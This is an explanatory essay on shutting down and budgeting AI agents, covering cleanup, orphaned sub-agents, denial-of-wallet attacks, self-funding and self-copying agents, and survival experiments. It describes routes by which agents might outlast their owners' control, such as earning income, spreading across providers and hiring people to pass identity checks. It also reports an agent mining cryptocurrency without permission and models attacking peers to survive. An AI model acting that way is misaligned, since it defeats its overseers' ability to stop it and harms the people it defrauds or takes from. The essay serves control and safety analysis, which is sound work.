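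Rules for retiring an agent can lead to the loss of records needed to investigate its mistakes. The Australian Government has added requirements for AI agents to its technical standard for public agencies. An agency that shuts down a system must securely end each agent's process, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and other resources that only that agent used. The list is useful because an administrator who ends the process may think the job is finished and forget the rest. But an agency that erased the logs on the same day couldn't investigate a mistake discovered a month later. It should first copy the logs somewhere safe and decide how long to keep them.

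Huawei Cloud lets customers delete a server that it froze for non-payment. They can't delete one that it froze after the public security department detected a violation, presumably because investigators may want the data on it.

### Should anyone keep a stopped agent's state?

Keeping an agent's state helps investigators and also lets people correct mistakes. In the earlier example, a monitor wrongly flagged about 1,000 harmless agents, and deleting them destroyed $2 million of work. If each agent's state takes up one gigabyte and storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping all 1,000 for three months would cost $60. Storage costs therefore give little reason to delete an agent as soon as it stops.

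There may also be a moral reason to keep a stopped agent recoverable. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that some AI systems might have interests that count morally. Since nobody can yet settle the question, they suggest storing enough information about the most advanced systems to reconstruct them later, so that people would have a chance to put things right if deletion turned out to have been wrong.

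In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, barring extreme cases. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. Anthropic's reasons included the possible welfare of the models and the interests of researchers and of users attached to older models.

This commitment covers models, not the agents that people build with them. One set of weights can serve millions of agents. The shop agent's notes on its suppliers aren't in the weights, so they can be deleted even if the model is preserved. If any moral status would belong to a particular agent with its own memories rather than to the model, Anthropic's promise protects the wrong thing. Bostrom and Shulman's argument can't settle where any moral status would lie, but it gives some reason to keep both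 when storage is cheap.

The most obvious reason not to keep an agent is that somebody may revive it. Maine reinstates a dissolved company only if the reasons for dissolving it no longer apply, but anyone with an agent's files and a working model account can restart it without fixing whatever made it stop. Like the delayed agent that worried Sterritt and Hinchey, even a harmless one could then act on instructions years out of date.

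A dormant agent's files may also contain keys. A thief who copied the keys could use the supplier's ordering system without starting the agent. The NCSC recommends giving such credentials the shortest workable lifetime, and suggests having a separate program add them to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds them. The dormant agent's files would then contain no usable credentials.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with storing the agent. Its notes may contain customers' names and addresses. European data protection law doesn't let a company keep personal information longer than it needs to, and in many cases people can ask the company to erase it. The chance that the agent matters morally, or that its owner will want it again, seems a weak reason to keep customers' personal information indefinitely.

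Most of these aims are compatible if the owner treats the agent's parts separately. The owner can revoke its keys as soon as it stops, since a restarted agent can get new ones. They can then copy its state to storage the agent can't reach, remove personal information that nobody needs for an investigation, and set a date for deleting the rest. This date acts as a lease on the files, which someone with a reason to keep them can renew.

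Encryption can make the final deletion more dependable. If the owner encrypts the agent's state before making any backups and stores the key separately, destroying the key makes every backup unreadable, including any the owner has forgotten. This gives deletion the main advantage of starvation, because all the copies depend on one thing the owner can take away. The method fails if somebody has copied the key, or if the agent saved its notes somewhere before the owner encrypted them.

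## What goes wrong when an agent is cut off in the middle of its work?

Suppose the shop's agent is ordering paper bags when its budget runs out. It has asked a supplier to set aside 5,000 bags and told the shop's bank to pay $200 for them. Its next step is to write the order in the shop's records, but too little of its budget is left for that step, so the host ends the process.

The budget has stopped the agent from spending more on computing, but the supplier is holding stock, the bank is about to send money, and the shop has no record of either. If the owner tops up the account and restarts the agent from its saved files, the agent will find that bags are low, see no record of an order, and may well buy them again.

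*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, lists duplicated side effects among the failures that can follow a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back what an agent has done.

### What carries on without the agent

Ending the agent's process doesn't end everything the agent has set in motion.

- The bank can make the payment without the agent, and the same goes for any other call that the agent has sent or placed in a queue.
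- The agent may have given other programs tokens, which are temporary keys that let them act on its behalf. If a delivery company's booking program holds a token that is valid for 24 hours, it can go on booking deliveries at the shop's expense until the token expires or somebody revokes it.
- Programs use locks to keep others from changing a record while they work on it. If the agent had locked the stock file, the shop's till may be unable to record sales until the lock expires or somebody removes it.
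- A server may start a scheduled job, such as a price check at six every morning, whether or not the agent that scheduled it still exists.
- Sub-agents may keep working on a task that nobody will collect.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) separates two easily confused questions: who still has permission after an owner withdraws it, and whether any token or unfinished task can still complete an action under the old permission. The protocol it proposes would certify that no token or task on its list can still complete such an action. The certification would presumably not cover a token that the agent passed on without anyone recording it.

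### Rules for cleaning up

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose a layer of software that manages agents on top of an ordinary operating system. When it ends an agent, it should follow fixed rules to cancel calls in progress, revoke tokens, close sessions (open connections to other systems) and save a final record for auditors. If it can't cancel a call, it should record an action that would compensate for it, or a limited plan for putting things right. In the shop's case, the record might show that the shop has sent $200 and is owed either 5,000 bags or a refund. Sharma and Shah don't report testing this design.

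If the host revokes the supplier's key before cancelling the reservation, it may have no way to cancel it. It is safer for the host to have a separate key that allows only cancellations, so that it can cut off the agent immediately and still clean up.

Database programmers have long used sagas to deal with half-finished work. A saga splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. If the bag order failed after the payment, the program would work backwards, first requesting a refund and then releasing the stock. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of language-model agents. It saves the inputs, outputs and context of each step, so the system can compensate for a step even if the agent that took it is no longer available. The shop needs this because an agent that has run out of money can't compensate for its own steps.

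However, SagaLLM relies on a language model to work out which action compensates for which, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may make up a compensating action. For common actions such as payments, a programmer can avoid this by specifying the compensation in advance.

Even a well-chosen compensation may not work. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensating is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail. The bank might refuse the refund, and an email can't be unsent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing one agent's work is harder when other agents are active at the same time. If the shop's sales agent has already promised some of the reserved bags to a customer, releasing them breaks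 that promise.

A harder problem is not knowing whether an action happened. Suppose the connection to the bank failed just after the agent sent the payment instruction, and the agent received only an error message. The bank may still have made the payment. If the host sends the instruction again, the shop may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the supplier may never get paid. The usual solution is to give each instruction a unique number and have the bank ignore any number it has already processed. The bank has to keep the list of processed numbers, so the shop can't make repeats safe just by improving its own records.

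### Doing less as the money runs out

It would be better if the agent had no half-finished order when its budget ran out. Foster contrasts a process, which fails when it runs out of resources, with an agent that does less as it nears the limit. Such an agent might simplify its approach, accept a lower-quality result or ask for more resources.

With $10 left, for example, the shop's agent could compare three suppliers instead of twenty. With $5 left, it could finish the order it had open and start no others. With $2 left, it could save its notes and tell the owner what remained to be done.

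Foster also wants the system around the agent to predict the agent's usage and step in before the budget runs out, because the agent may have done something irreversible by the time it does. He proposes both ideas as research problems and doesn't test them. Both depend on good estimates. If an agent estimates that finishing an order will cost $2 and it actually costs $6, the agent may still stop halfway, so the host needs a hard limit as well.

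The owner should also know when the agent is doing less. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns in *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* against systems that lower their quality without telling users. Without being told, an owner might sign a contract believing the agent had compared twenty suppliers when it had compared only three.

### Orphans and unwanted restarts

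Stopping an agent is even messier when it coordinates others. If the shop's agent has started five sub-agents to question suppliers and its host then stops it, the orphaned sub-agents keep spending money.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest three controls for this in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They present the controls as options for organisations to choose from and don't report testing them.

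One way to stop sub-agents along with their coordinator is recursive shutdown, in which the coordinator signals them to shut down when it does. If the host ends the coordinator without warning, the coordinator may never send the signal, so the host should be able to send it instead. The sub-agents could also stop when they no longer receive the coordinator's heartbeats.

A time limit on every agent also stops orphans, even if no signal reaches them. How long an orphan can run depends on how its limit is set. *EffGen* (2026) describes software for building agents from small language models. By default, the software gives a sub-agent half of its parent's time limit. Suppose the parent has 60 minutes and starts a sub-agent after 50. If the sub-agent's 30 minutes run from its own start, it can continue for 20 minutes after its parent's time is up. Baumann avoided this in the 1990s by letting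 a child inherit only the parent's remaining time.

Reid and colleagues also suggest caps on the number of sub-agents running at once, the rate at which they make calls and the resources they use. If each of the five orphans spends $0.10 a minute, they spend $720 a day together. A shared spending cap of $20 would stop them after 40 minutes. The cap works without anyone having to identify them as orphans, so it is a good last resort when the other two controls fail.

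Someone also needs the authority to stop an orphaned sub-agent. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which only a sub-agent's direct parent and the main agent at the top may end it. If one outage takes down both, no other agent has permission, so the host must keep the power to stop it.

The opposite problem occurs when a supervising program treats a deliberate stop as a crash and restarts the agent. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across groups of servers, by default restarts a program even if the system has just killed it for using too much memory. If each restart gave an agent a new budget of $1.00, which counts as a refill in Banu's theorem, and the agent spent it in five minutes, it would spend $288 a day without ever exceeding its budget.

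*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) closes this loophole by attaching the budget to the task instead of the process. The host grants each part of a task its allowance of tokens once, and an agent can't get another by retrying, restarting or taking a new name. The supervising program should also record why an agent stopped, so that it restarts agents that crashed but not those that reached a limit. The EffGen software retries failed sub-agents by default, so its users should check how it distinguishes crashes from reached limits.

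### Using an automatic stop as a weapon

If an agent stops when its money runs out, an outsider can stop it by making it spend that money. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied this attack, called denial of wallet. The attacker only needs control of an outside service the agent already uses, such as a price list, and doesn't need the operator's passwords or access to the operator's computers.

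When the agent requests a price, the service returns a believable answer, padded with useless text, and a suggestion to look at the next page. If the agent's program sends the model the whole history at each step, the shop pays for the padding every time. The bill keeps growing unless the agent has a budget, in which case the attack uses it up and the agent stops.

Zhang and colleagues ran such attacks against six model families. Of the 69 attack sessions they could price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost $0.025. A $100 budget would pay for 4,000 sessions at $0.025 each, but only 29 at $3.40.

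They also summarise other researchers' measurements. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), malicious tools made agents produce up to 658 times as much text as usual. The agents still completed their tasks correctly, so an owner who checked only the results would not have noticed. *Clawdrain* (2026) tested a malicious add-on for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in a realistic setup and found that it multiplied token use by six or seven. A third group examined 20 open-source agents and found 36 flaws that could drain resources, spread across 16 of the agents.

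These results come from researchers' tests, not attacks on working businesses. They show that draining an agent is feasible, but not how often anyone does it. The multiples aren't directly comparable because the studies measured different things.

A tighter budget reduces what an attack can cost, but it also makes the agent easier to stop and can interrupt legitimate work. When Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate tasks with a fixed cap of $0.10 each, it completed 13. It completed 22 when the host instead released more money as it verified progress. Releasing money this way seems better than a fixed cap, because padding alone produces no progress for the host to verify. But the comparison covered only one model and 24 tasks.

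An attacker can also stop an agent by blocking the renewal of its lease. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with 70-second leases, a 60-second outage of the renewal server stopped them all. An attacker could do the same by flooding that server with traffic for a minute, without needing access to any of the agents. Signing the renewal messages would prevent forgeries but wouldn't help the messages get through, so the owner needs the same defences as against an accidental outage. The measurements above cover only extra spending, so they don't show how well agents would withstand this attack.

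Either attack does more harm if the attacker can choose the moment. Stopping the shop's agent overnight may do no harm, but stopping it after a $200 payment and before it records the payment leaves the owner to work out what happened to the money.

### Keeping enough back to clean up

An agent can avoid running out of money halfway through by keeping a reserve for cleanup. Suppose it has $1.00, each step costs $0.10, and cleaning up would cost $0.25. It must not start any step that would leave it with less than $0.25.

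An agent that starts with $1.00 and spends $0.10 per step has $0.30 left after seven steps. An eighth step would leave $0.20, which is less than the $0.25 it needs for cleanup, so it stops working and cleans up, finishing with $0.05. Without the reserve, it could have taken ten steps. With a budget B, a reserve R and a cost of c per step, the number of steps is (B − R)/c, rounded down.

As with a spending cap, the check has to use the most that a step could cost. If steps usually cost $0.10 but could cost $0.20, the agent needs $0.45 before starting each one. After five steps at the usual price it has $0.50 and can take a sixth. It then has $0.40 and must stop, one step earlier than if every step were certain to cost $0.10.

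Sometimes the reserve also has to grow as the agent works. Suppose that, instead of a flat $0.25, cleanup costs $0.05 for each step the agent has taken. After six steps, the agent has $0.40 and would need $0.30 to undo them. After seven, it would have $0.30 and need $0.35, so it must stop at six. (The Internet Computer's freezing threshold adjusts in a similar way.)

A reserve is dangerous if the agent is harmful, because it lets the agent keep acting after being told that its time is up. An agent that controls its last $0.30 can take three more steps, and one step is enough to send the customer list to a stranger.

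The host can solve this by holding the reserve and doing the cleanup itself. It gives the agent $0.75 and keeps $0.25, which the agent can never access. The agent can still take seven steps, but when it can't afford another, the host ends it. The host then runs its own program, which can only cancel calls, revoke tokens, release locks and record what it has done.

For this to work, the host needs a record of what the agent left unfinished. In the design by Chen and colleagues, every call to a model or a tool passes through the host, which records it before sending it on. The host would find the $200 payment in its log even though the agent never recorded the order. If it was unclear whether the payment had gone through, the host would have to check with the bank before trying again. If it was still unclear after that, the host would not be allowed to repeat the payment.

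In Chen and colleagues' system, the host sets aside a fixed share of the token budget at the start, which no restart or retry can refill, and limits the number of recovery attempts. The host uses this reserve to resume interrupted work as well as to sort out what happened, so it would need a stricter rule for an agent suspected of doing harm. Chen and colleagues report that the system kept total token use within its bounds in experiments. Their guarantees assume that nobody has broken into the host and that the host can detect all of the agent's outside effects.

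A fixed cleanup program is also no substitute for the owner's judgment. If it is written to cancel every open reservation, it might release the last 5,000 bags available before Christmas. A rival who wanted those bags could use up the agent's budget to make the host release them. The host should therefore revoke the agent's tokens immediately but could keep the reservation until it expires or the owner decides what to do with it.

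## What if the agent can earn or find its own resources?

Banu's limit on the number of steps an agent can take depends on nobody refilling the agent's budget. An agent that sells something may be able to refill the budget itself, without its owner agreeing or even noticing. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen released Automaton, an open-source agent meant to support itself this way.

### An agent with its own wallet

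When somebody first starts an automaton, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, uses the wallet to get an access key, and begins following a "genesis prompt", an instruction from its creator. It rents a server and access to language models from Conway Cloud, a service run by the same project, and pays in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. Conway Cloud requires no account or proof of identity, as Christopher (2026) explained in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* a few days after the launch.

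The project's guide, Conway Research's *Automaton*, sets out four tiers that depend on the agent's credit balance:

| Tier | What changes |
|---|---|
| Normal | The agent uses a leading model and runs its scheduled checks often |
| Low compute | It switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | It uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income |
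| Dead | The balance is zero and the agent stops |

The low-compute tier is close to Foster's proposal for an agent that does less as its money runs out. In the critical tier, however, the agent spends its last credits looking for more money rather than finishing or undoing open work.

Accounts differ on what happens when the agent's credit reaches zero. The guide says the agent stops at that point, while the project's fuller documentation describes an hour's grace. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a Tiphis article signed by an automaton that calls itself Fortune Cat, says there is no grace period. Even an hour's grace would help only if the owner was watching.

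A successful automaton can also copy itself. It rents another server, puts money into a new wallet, writes the copy's genesis prompt and lets it run. The parent funds the copy from its own money, as in Telescript, but that no longer limits the whole family if each copy can earn more.

### How long the money lasts

Income lengthens an agent's runway:

runway = balance / (daily cost − daily income)

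With $100, costs of $5 a day and no income, the shop's agent can run for 20 days. If it earns $3 a day, it loses $2 a day and can run for 50 days. At $4 of income it can run for 100 days, and at $4.90 for 1,000. Once income reaches $5, the money never runs out. An owner who expects the money to run out after three weeks could therefore be badly wrong, even if the agent is still making a small loss.

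*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the break-even condition as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue and C its total cost over the same period. The cost includes model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and money wasted on failed attempts.

An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. Suppose it spends $5 a day and a customer pays it $150 at the end of every 30 days. If it starts with $100, it will run out on day 20, before the first payment arrives.

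Luck also affects whether an agent runs out of money. Suppose an agent costs $5 a day to run and earns either $10 or nothing each day, with equal chances. Its average income equals its cost, but it is certain to hit zero eventually because a long enough series of even bets always includes losses that wipe out the balance. If the chance of a good day is 55%, the agent makes an average profit of 50 cents a day and may run forever, but a small starting balance can still stop it. The chance that it ever runs out is (0.45/0.55)^20, or about 2%, if it starts with $100, which covers 20 bad days. If it starts with $15, the chance is (0.45/0.55)^3, or about 55%.

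All of this assumes that the agent pays for what it uses, but an agent may also take resources without permission. In 2026, a team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an agent had mined cryptocurrency on the team's computers.

### How such agents have fared

Almost everything known about this comes from people who build or sell such agents. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen claimed that thousands of automatons were already running. He was vague about which of them made money and how, and said successful agents would keep their methods secret. He also said he had been loading server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents used them up within minutes, and he had reached the limit on his credit cards. If so, many automatons were running on Wen's money. Christopher, writing the same week, noted that nobody had verified whether Conway Cloud worked at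 any meaningful scale.

Fortune Cat reports having run for more than 230 hours, with about $7.61 left. It had started 371 worker agents, and none were still running. It describes them as short-lived, so many may have finished their work. Tiphis lists several ways of earning money that it claims work, but it gives no income figures and ends by asking readers for tips.

A platform called build or die publishes more numbers, all self-reported. It gives each agent a server, a wallet and a deposit, and charges the deposit for everything the agent uses. Its maker, Raven, reported at an early stage in *build or die* that 23 agents had launched and 13 had died. By May 2026, build or die's *The Graveyard* listed 66 dead agents, and in June its *Live Bots* listed 14 live ones.

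These counts can't be used to calculate a survival rate, because they come from different dates and owners can keep their agents off the public pages. The platform also counts some agents as dead even though they never ran out of money. Of 20 entries in the graveyard, five are labeled "user killed", six are labeled "budget exhausted", and nine have no cause listed.

In April 2026, build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) listed the eight public agents that had spent the most, a total of $51.73 over 37 days. Each seems to have started with a $15 deposit, and their deposits had since risen by a total of $1.02. For the three agents whose sales were also listed, the increase in cents almost exactly matches the number of one-cent calls they sold. If the increases are earnings, the eight agents had earned back about 2% of what they spent.

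One of them, bridge-tracker, sold data about transfers between blockchains at one cent a request. It had spent $6.96, or about 19 cents a day. It needed 19 paying requests a day to break even, but had received only 32 in total.

Some of the customers were other agents. build or die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* describes an agent that made 49 paid sales to other bots in 26 days, which comes to 49 cents at its price of one cent per sale. Such sales extend the seller's running time by reducing the buyer's, so a population of agents can't support itself this way unless somebody outside it is also paying.

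build or die still says that many agents earn money, which may be true, but its figures don't show any of these eight covering its costs. They come from one small platform with tiny deposits, and the agents ran on models from early 2026 or before. Stronger models might build better services. They would still need to find customers.

When an agent's balance on the platform reaches zero, its owner has 24 hours to rescue it with a new deposit. Otherwise, the platform releases the server but keeps the wallet and the agent's public history. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by build or die, describes this as deleting agents that can't pay their way.

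### A profitable fraud survives

The main objection to this kind of stop is that it measures the wrong thing. It removes agents that don't pay their way, which may have little to do with whether they do harm. Suppose four agents each start with $100 and cost $5 a day:

| What the agent does | Income a day | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Sends free flood warnings to a village | $0 | 20 days |
| Runs a scam that fools almost nobody | $1 | 25 days |
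| Sells accurate translations | $6 | No end |
| Tricks people into revealing their bank passwords | $50 | No end |

The agent running the failed scam outlasts the one sending flood warnings. The shop's own agent would last no longer than the flood-warning agent, because the money it saves on paper bags goes to the shop rather than into the agent's account.

Conway Research tries to address this with three laws, which each automaton receives and passes on to its copies. The agent must never harm anyone, must support itself through honest work, and must accept being shut down rather than break the first law. But these are instructions to a language model, and the automatic stop doesn't depend on whether the agent follows them. Stolen money raises the balance as much as earned money does, so if an automaton profits from breaking its laws, the tier system gives it a better model.

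Qu and colleagues predict that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that spam or fraud pays better than legal work and gradually turn to it, even if its developer meant no harm. They give no example of an agent that has done this. They think that training a model to respect legal and ethical limits would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

A fixed budget doesn't detect fraud either, but it eventually stops a fraudulent agent. The owner also has to return each time the agent needs more money, and can then check what it has been doing. Self-funding removes that opportunity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made a related complaint about Automaton in February 2026. According to Christopher, Buterin thought such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI, which he considered the wrong direction.

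A fairly simple way to let an agent earn money without letting it extend its own life is to keep its earnings out of its budget. Customers pay the owner, who gives the agent a fixed allowance. Qu and colleagues describe something close to this, in which an agent and its copies share a wallet with the developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the money. They contrast it with giving each copy its own wallet, and with a mixed arrangement in which each copy keeps what it needs and passes part of any surplus to the developer. They expect the shared and mixed arrangements to appear first, because developers want the profits. That is mildly reassuring, although only the shared wallet clearly lets the developer stop the agents by cutting off their money.

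### Selection among copies

Copying could make the problem worse even if no agent ever changes its behaviour. Suppose that 99 honest agents and one fraudulent agent all copy themselves whenever they can afford to. The honest ones double in number every 30 days. The fraud earns more, so its family doubles every 20 days. After 360 days, the honest agents have doubled 12 times and the frauds 18 times. That makes 99 × 4,096 = 405,504 honest agents and 262,144 fraudulent ones, so frauds have gone from 1% of the population to 39%. (The numbers are invented, and customers or servers would run out long before then.)

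The ecologist Thomas Ray observed something like this in Tierra, a simulation he described in 1991. Short programs copied themselves inside a block of computer memory, with occasional random errors. When the memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper killed programs to make room, without any human review. It generally took the oldest first, but programs that executed their instructions badly moved up the queue.

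Ray started with a program of 80 instructions. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon evolved, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts that resisted them evolved later. The reaper treated every program alike, and parasites did well under it because they were short and quick to copy. Tierra supports the idea that an automatic rule for removing programs shapes the ones that remain, in ways its designer may not have chosen. It is weak evidence about fraud, because its programs changed by random error, had no customers to cheat, and ran on a simulated computer that they couldn't leave.

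*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates agents that are closer to Automaton. Each agent is a rented server that shares freely licensed videos, holds Bitcoin, and decides every 12 hours whether to extend its own lease or pay for a copy of itself. The copy receives 40% of the Bitcoin that its parent has left after the costs of creating it. A server with less than two days remaining sends its money to the richest server it can find, so the group keeps the money when that server shuts down.

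Without income, copying makes a family of agents run out of money much sooner. In one run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the first server €10,000 and no income. The family grew to 33 servers, all within the first 25 days, and the last server expired on day 153. At the €98 monthly rent they assume, the same money would have kept a single server running for about 3,060 days, or more than eight years.

In a second run, the servers received far more income than they could realistically earn, but this income paused whenever the population reached 60. Each server also inherited a trait called caution, with small random changes. The more cautious a server was, the more money it had to keep back when making a copy. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected cautious servers to copy more slowly but survive better when income stopped.

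After day 200, when the families had had time to diverge, the less cautious half of the servers copied itself about 50% faster than the cautious half while income lasted. But the cautious half showed no advantage in survival. When income stopped, about 0.9% of its servers died each day, compared with 0.7% of the others.

The population figures don't support Dogariu and Pouwelse's conclusion that selection favoured the less cautious servers. On day 450, servers in the lowest range of caution made up about 40% of the population, and those in the highest range about 43%. This may be partly because the program moved each copy's caution part of the way back towards its original value. Selection was weaker among these servers than the invented example of 99 honest agents and one fraud suggests.

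Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is the closest equivalent to Tierra that uses language models and real money. Its agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, raise money by issuing digital tokens, and create successors. Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong published a case study of it in 2025. According to the summary in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), agents survived or died out under market pressure, some exploited the platform's rules, and descendants came to behave differently from one another.

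It is hard to tell how much of this was selection. Hu and Fangting attribute the agents' growing ideological differences to their exposure to social media. Qu and colleagues point out that most such projects depend on one source of income, usually speculative "meme" tokens, so an agent survives by attracting speculators' attention. That seems a poor way to select for usefulness, but it isn't the same as selecting for harm. Nobody seems to have shown fraud spreading through a population of self-funding language-model agents, though the incentive and the ability to copy both exist.

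### What providers can still switch off

Money doesn't make an agent independent of the people who run its computers. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. A Level 1 agent relies on a sponsor to pay for it. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but still runs on a particular host. A Level 3 agent can copy itself to other hosts, and a Level 4 agent can also change its own strategies and code as conditions change. They stress that a host can disable a Level 2 agent whatever its balance. Ending the agent's process stops it immediately if it has no copies elsewhere.

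This has probably already happened on a small scale. The home page of build or die now reads "Season One is offline" and gives no reason. Any agents that still had money when the platform closed presumably stopped along with the bankrupt ones.

Copying itself doesn't protect an agent much if every copy depends on the same supplier. Automatons can copy themselves, but they rent their servers and model access through Conway Cloud, whose operators could cut off an automaton and all its copies. The servers in Dogariu and Pouwelse's design all depend on a shared code repository, which each one checks every 60 seconds, installing whatever it finds. Dogariu and Pouwelse list this as a risk, because anyone who took over the repository would control all the servers. The repository also serves as an off switch for a network with no human operator, at least until Dogariu and Pouwelse replace it with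 voting on updates.

Qu and colleagues argue that if the copies spread across many providers, they persist as long as new ones appear faster than providers take them down. In the earlier example, a family of frauds that doubles every 20 days grows by about 3.5% a day, so providers would have to take down more than that share each day to shrink it. But the honest agents were growing by about 2.3% a day, so taking down only 1.2% of the frauds each day would stop them from becoming a larger share of the population. Providers can therefore reverse the effect of selection without catching every fraud, as long as they don't take down honest agents at the same rate.

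Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies, platforms and governments can make self-funding agents rarer, but say they can't prevent them, because an agent can move to another provider or country. They are probably right. Making these agents rarer still helps a lot when the worry is that their numbers could keep doubling, and each move costs the agent money.

Payment is another point of control. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. A stablecoin issuer, however, can freeze its tokens in that wallet. Hu and Fangting expect control to move towards companies like these, including those that run the websites people use to reach blockchain services. Those website operators could stop listing an agent.

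Identity checks would make it harder for an agent to open accounts. Qu and colleagues suggest using tests that distinguish people from software in sensitive settings, and watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental. But Conway Cloud exists partly to avoid identity checks, and agents can already hire people through a site called RentaHuman, so an agent could pay somebody to pass a check for it.

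### Agents that outlive their owners

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting invent a future institution to find its flaws. They start from an agent that runs on a blockchain and earns its own money. Its owner dies or loses the keys, or the members of the online organisation behind it drift away. Nothing on the blockchain changes, so the agent keeps running with no one in charge. If its money runs out, it freezes, but anyone can revive it with a payment, even decades later. They call such agents "feral", after domestic animals that have gone wild.

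Fully self-supporting agents are still mostly an idea. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on a public blockchain that pays a charge in every cycle and can't continue if its balance is below a set floor, but the agent doesn't yet earn anything.

Hu and Fangting's agent would keep its keys in sealed hardware, a protected area of a processor that not even the machine's operator can read. A companion design, *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), would also put the agent's program and language model there, so the operator couldn't copy the agent's keys or alter its code. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), sealed hardware provides a check on the code at launch, isolation while it runs, protected input and secure storage. None of these keeps the machine switched on, and the operator can still unplug it, so the agent needs a second machine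 ready somewhere else.

The blockchain part is harder to stop because no single operator can remove it. Hu and Fangting give the example of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Nobody had the power to halt the contract, which was doing what its code allowed.

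Ethereum's developers first proposed that the network refuse any transaction that touched the stolen money. Researchers noticed that an attacker could submit long computations that ended by touching that money. The network's computers would do the work, reject the transaction and collect no fee. Gas exists to prevent this kind of free computation, so the developers dropped the plan.

In July they adopted a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that its computers had to install to stay on the new version. It moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused the change and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Stopping one contract had taken about a month and split the network in two. It was possible only because The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, so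 the fork would have come too late to stop an agent that moved its money every day.

The fork shows that people can change a blockchain's rules if enough of them agree, so "unstoppable" is too strong a word. But such changes are rare. Ethereum never made one for the frozen Parity wallets, and a change to stop an agent that had robbed only a few people would probably attract less support than either case did.

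As a remedy, Hu and Fangting imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on Ethereum to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, verified members of the public vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

They also played the attackers' side and soon found ways around it. Criminals could take over the agent by bribing witnesses to declare its living owner dead. Worse, a system that hands over a valuable agent when a particular person dies gives somebody a reason to kill that person. More witnesses and waiting periods would help with false reports, but they would add the sort of institutions that blockchains were supposed to do without. In the last round, the agent buys false identity papers, hires people to pass the checks, and becomes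 its own owner through inheritance.

They rule out termination because their imagined agent has no off switch. A developer could build one in before launch, though, by writing a lease into the contract that the owner has to renew every few months. If the owner died, the lease would lapse and the agent would stop without anyone having to prove the death. Only the remaining money would be left to inherit. A developer who wants the agent to run forever would leave the lease out. Hu and Fangting's standard has the same gap, because nobody can make an agent on an open blockchain adopt it.

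## Does the prospect of running out change what an agent does?

A falling balance can change what an agent does before the money runs out, if the agent knows it is running out. With $5 left, the shop's agent might finish its open order and write up its notes. It might also bill the shop's customers for goods they never bought. Researchers have looked for both kinds of behaviour in simulations where a language-model agent stops when a resource runs out, though developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

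### Starving on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on the 1996 simulation Sugarscape. An agent uses two units of energy to move or one to stay put, and gains 50 when it lands on food. An agent that runs out of energy "dies", and the simulation removes it. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules and, at every step, the agent's energy, but no instruction to survive.

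In the scarcity test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere on the grid. Of the eight models, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of its trials. An attack could only delay running out, because the winner still had nothing to eat, but the agents couldn't know this because they saw only nearby squares.

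The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop seems at least as likely to show how much the behaviour depended on the prompt's wording.

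The percentages and their spread fit six trials per setting, so GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap that wide would still turn up about 8% of the time.

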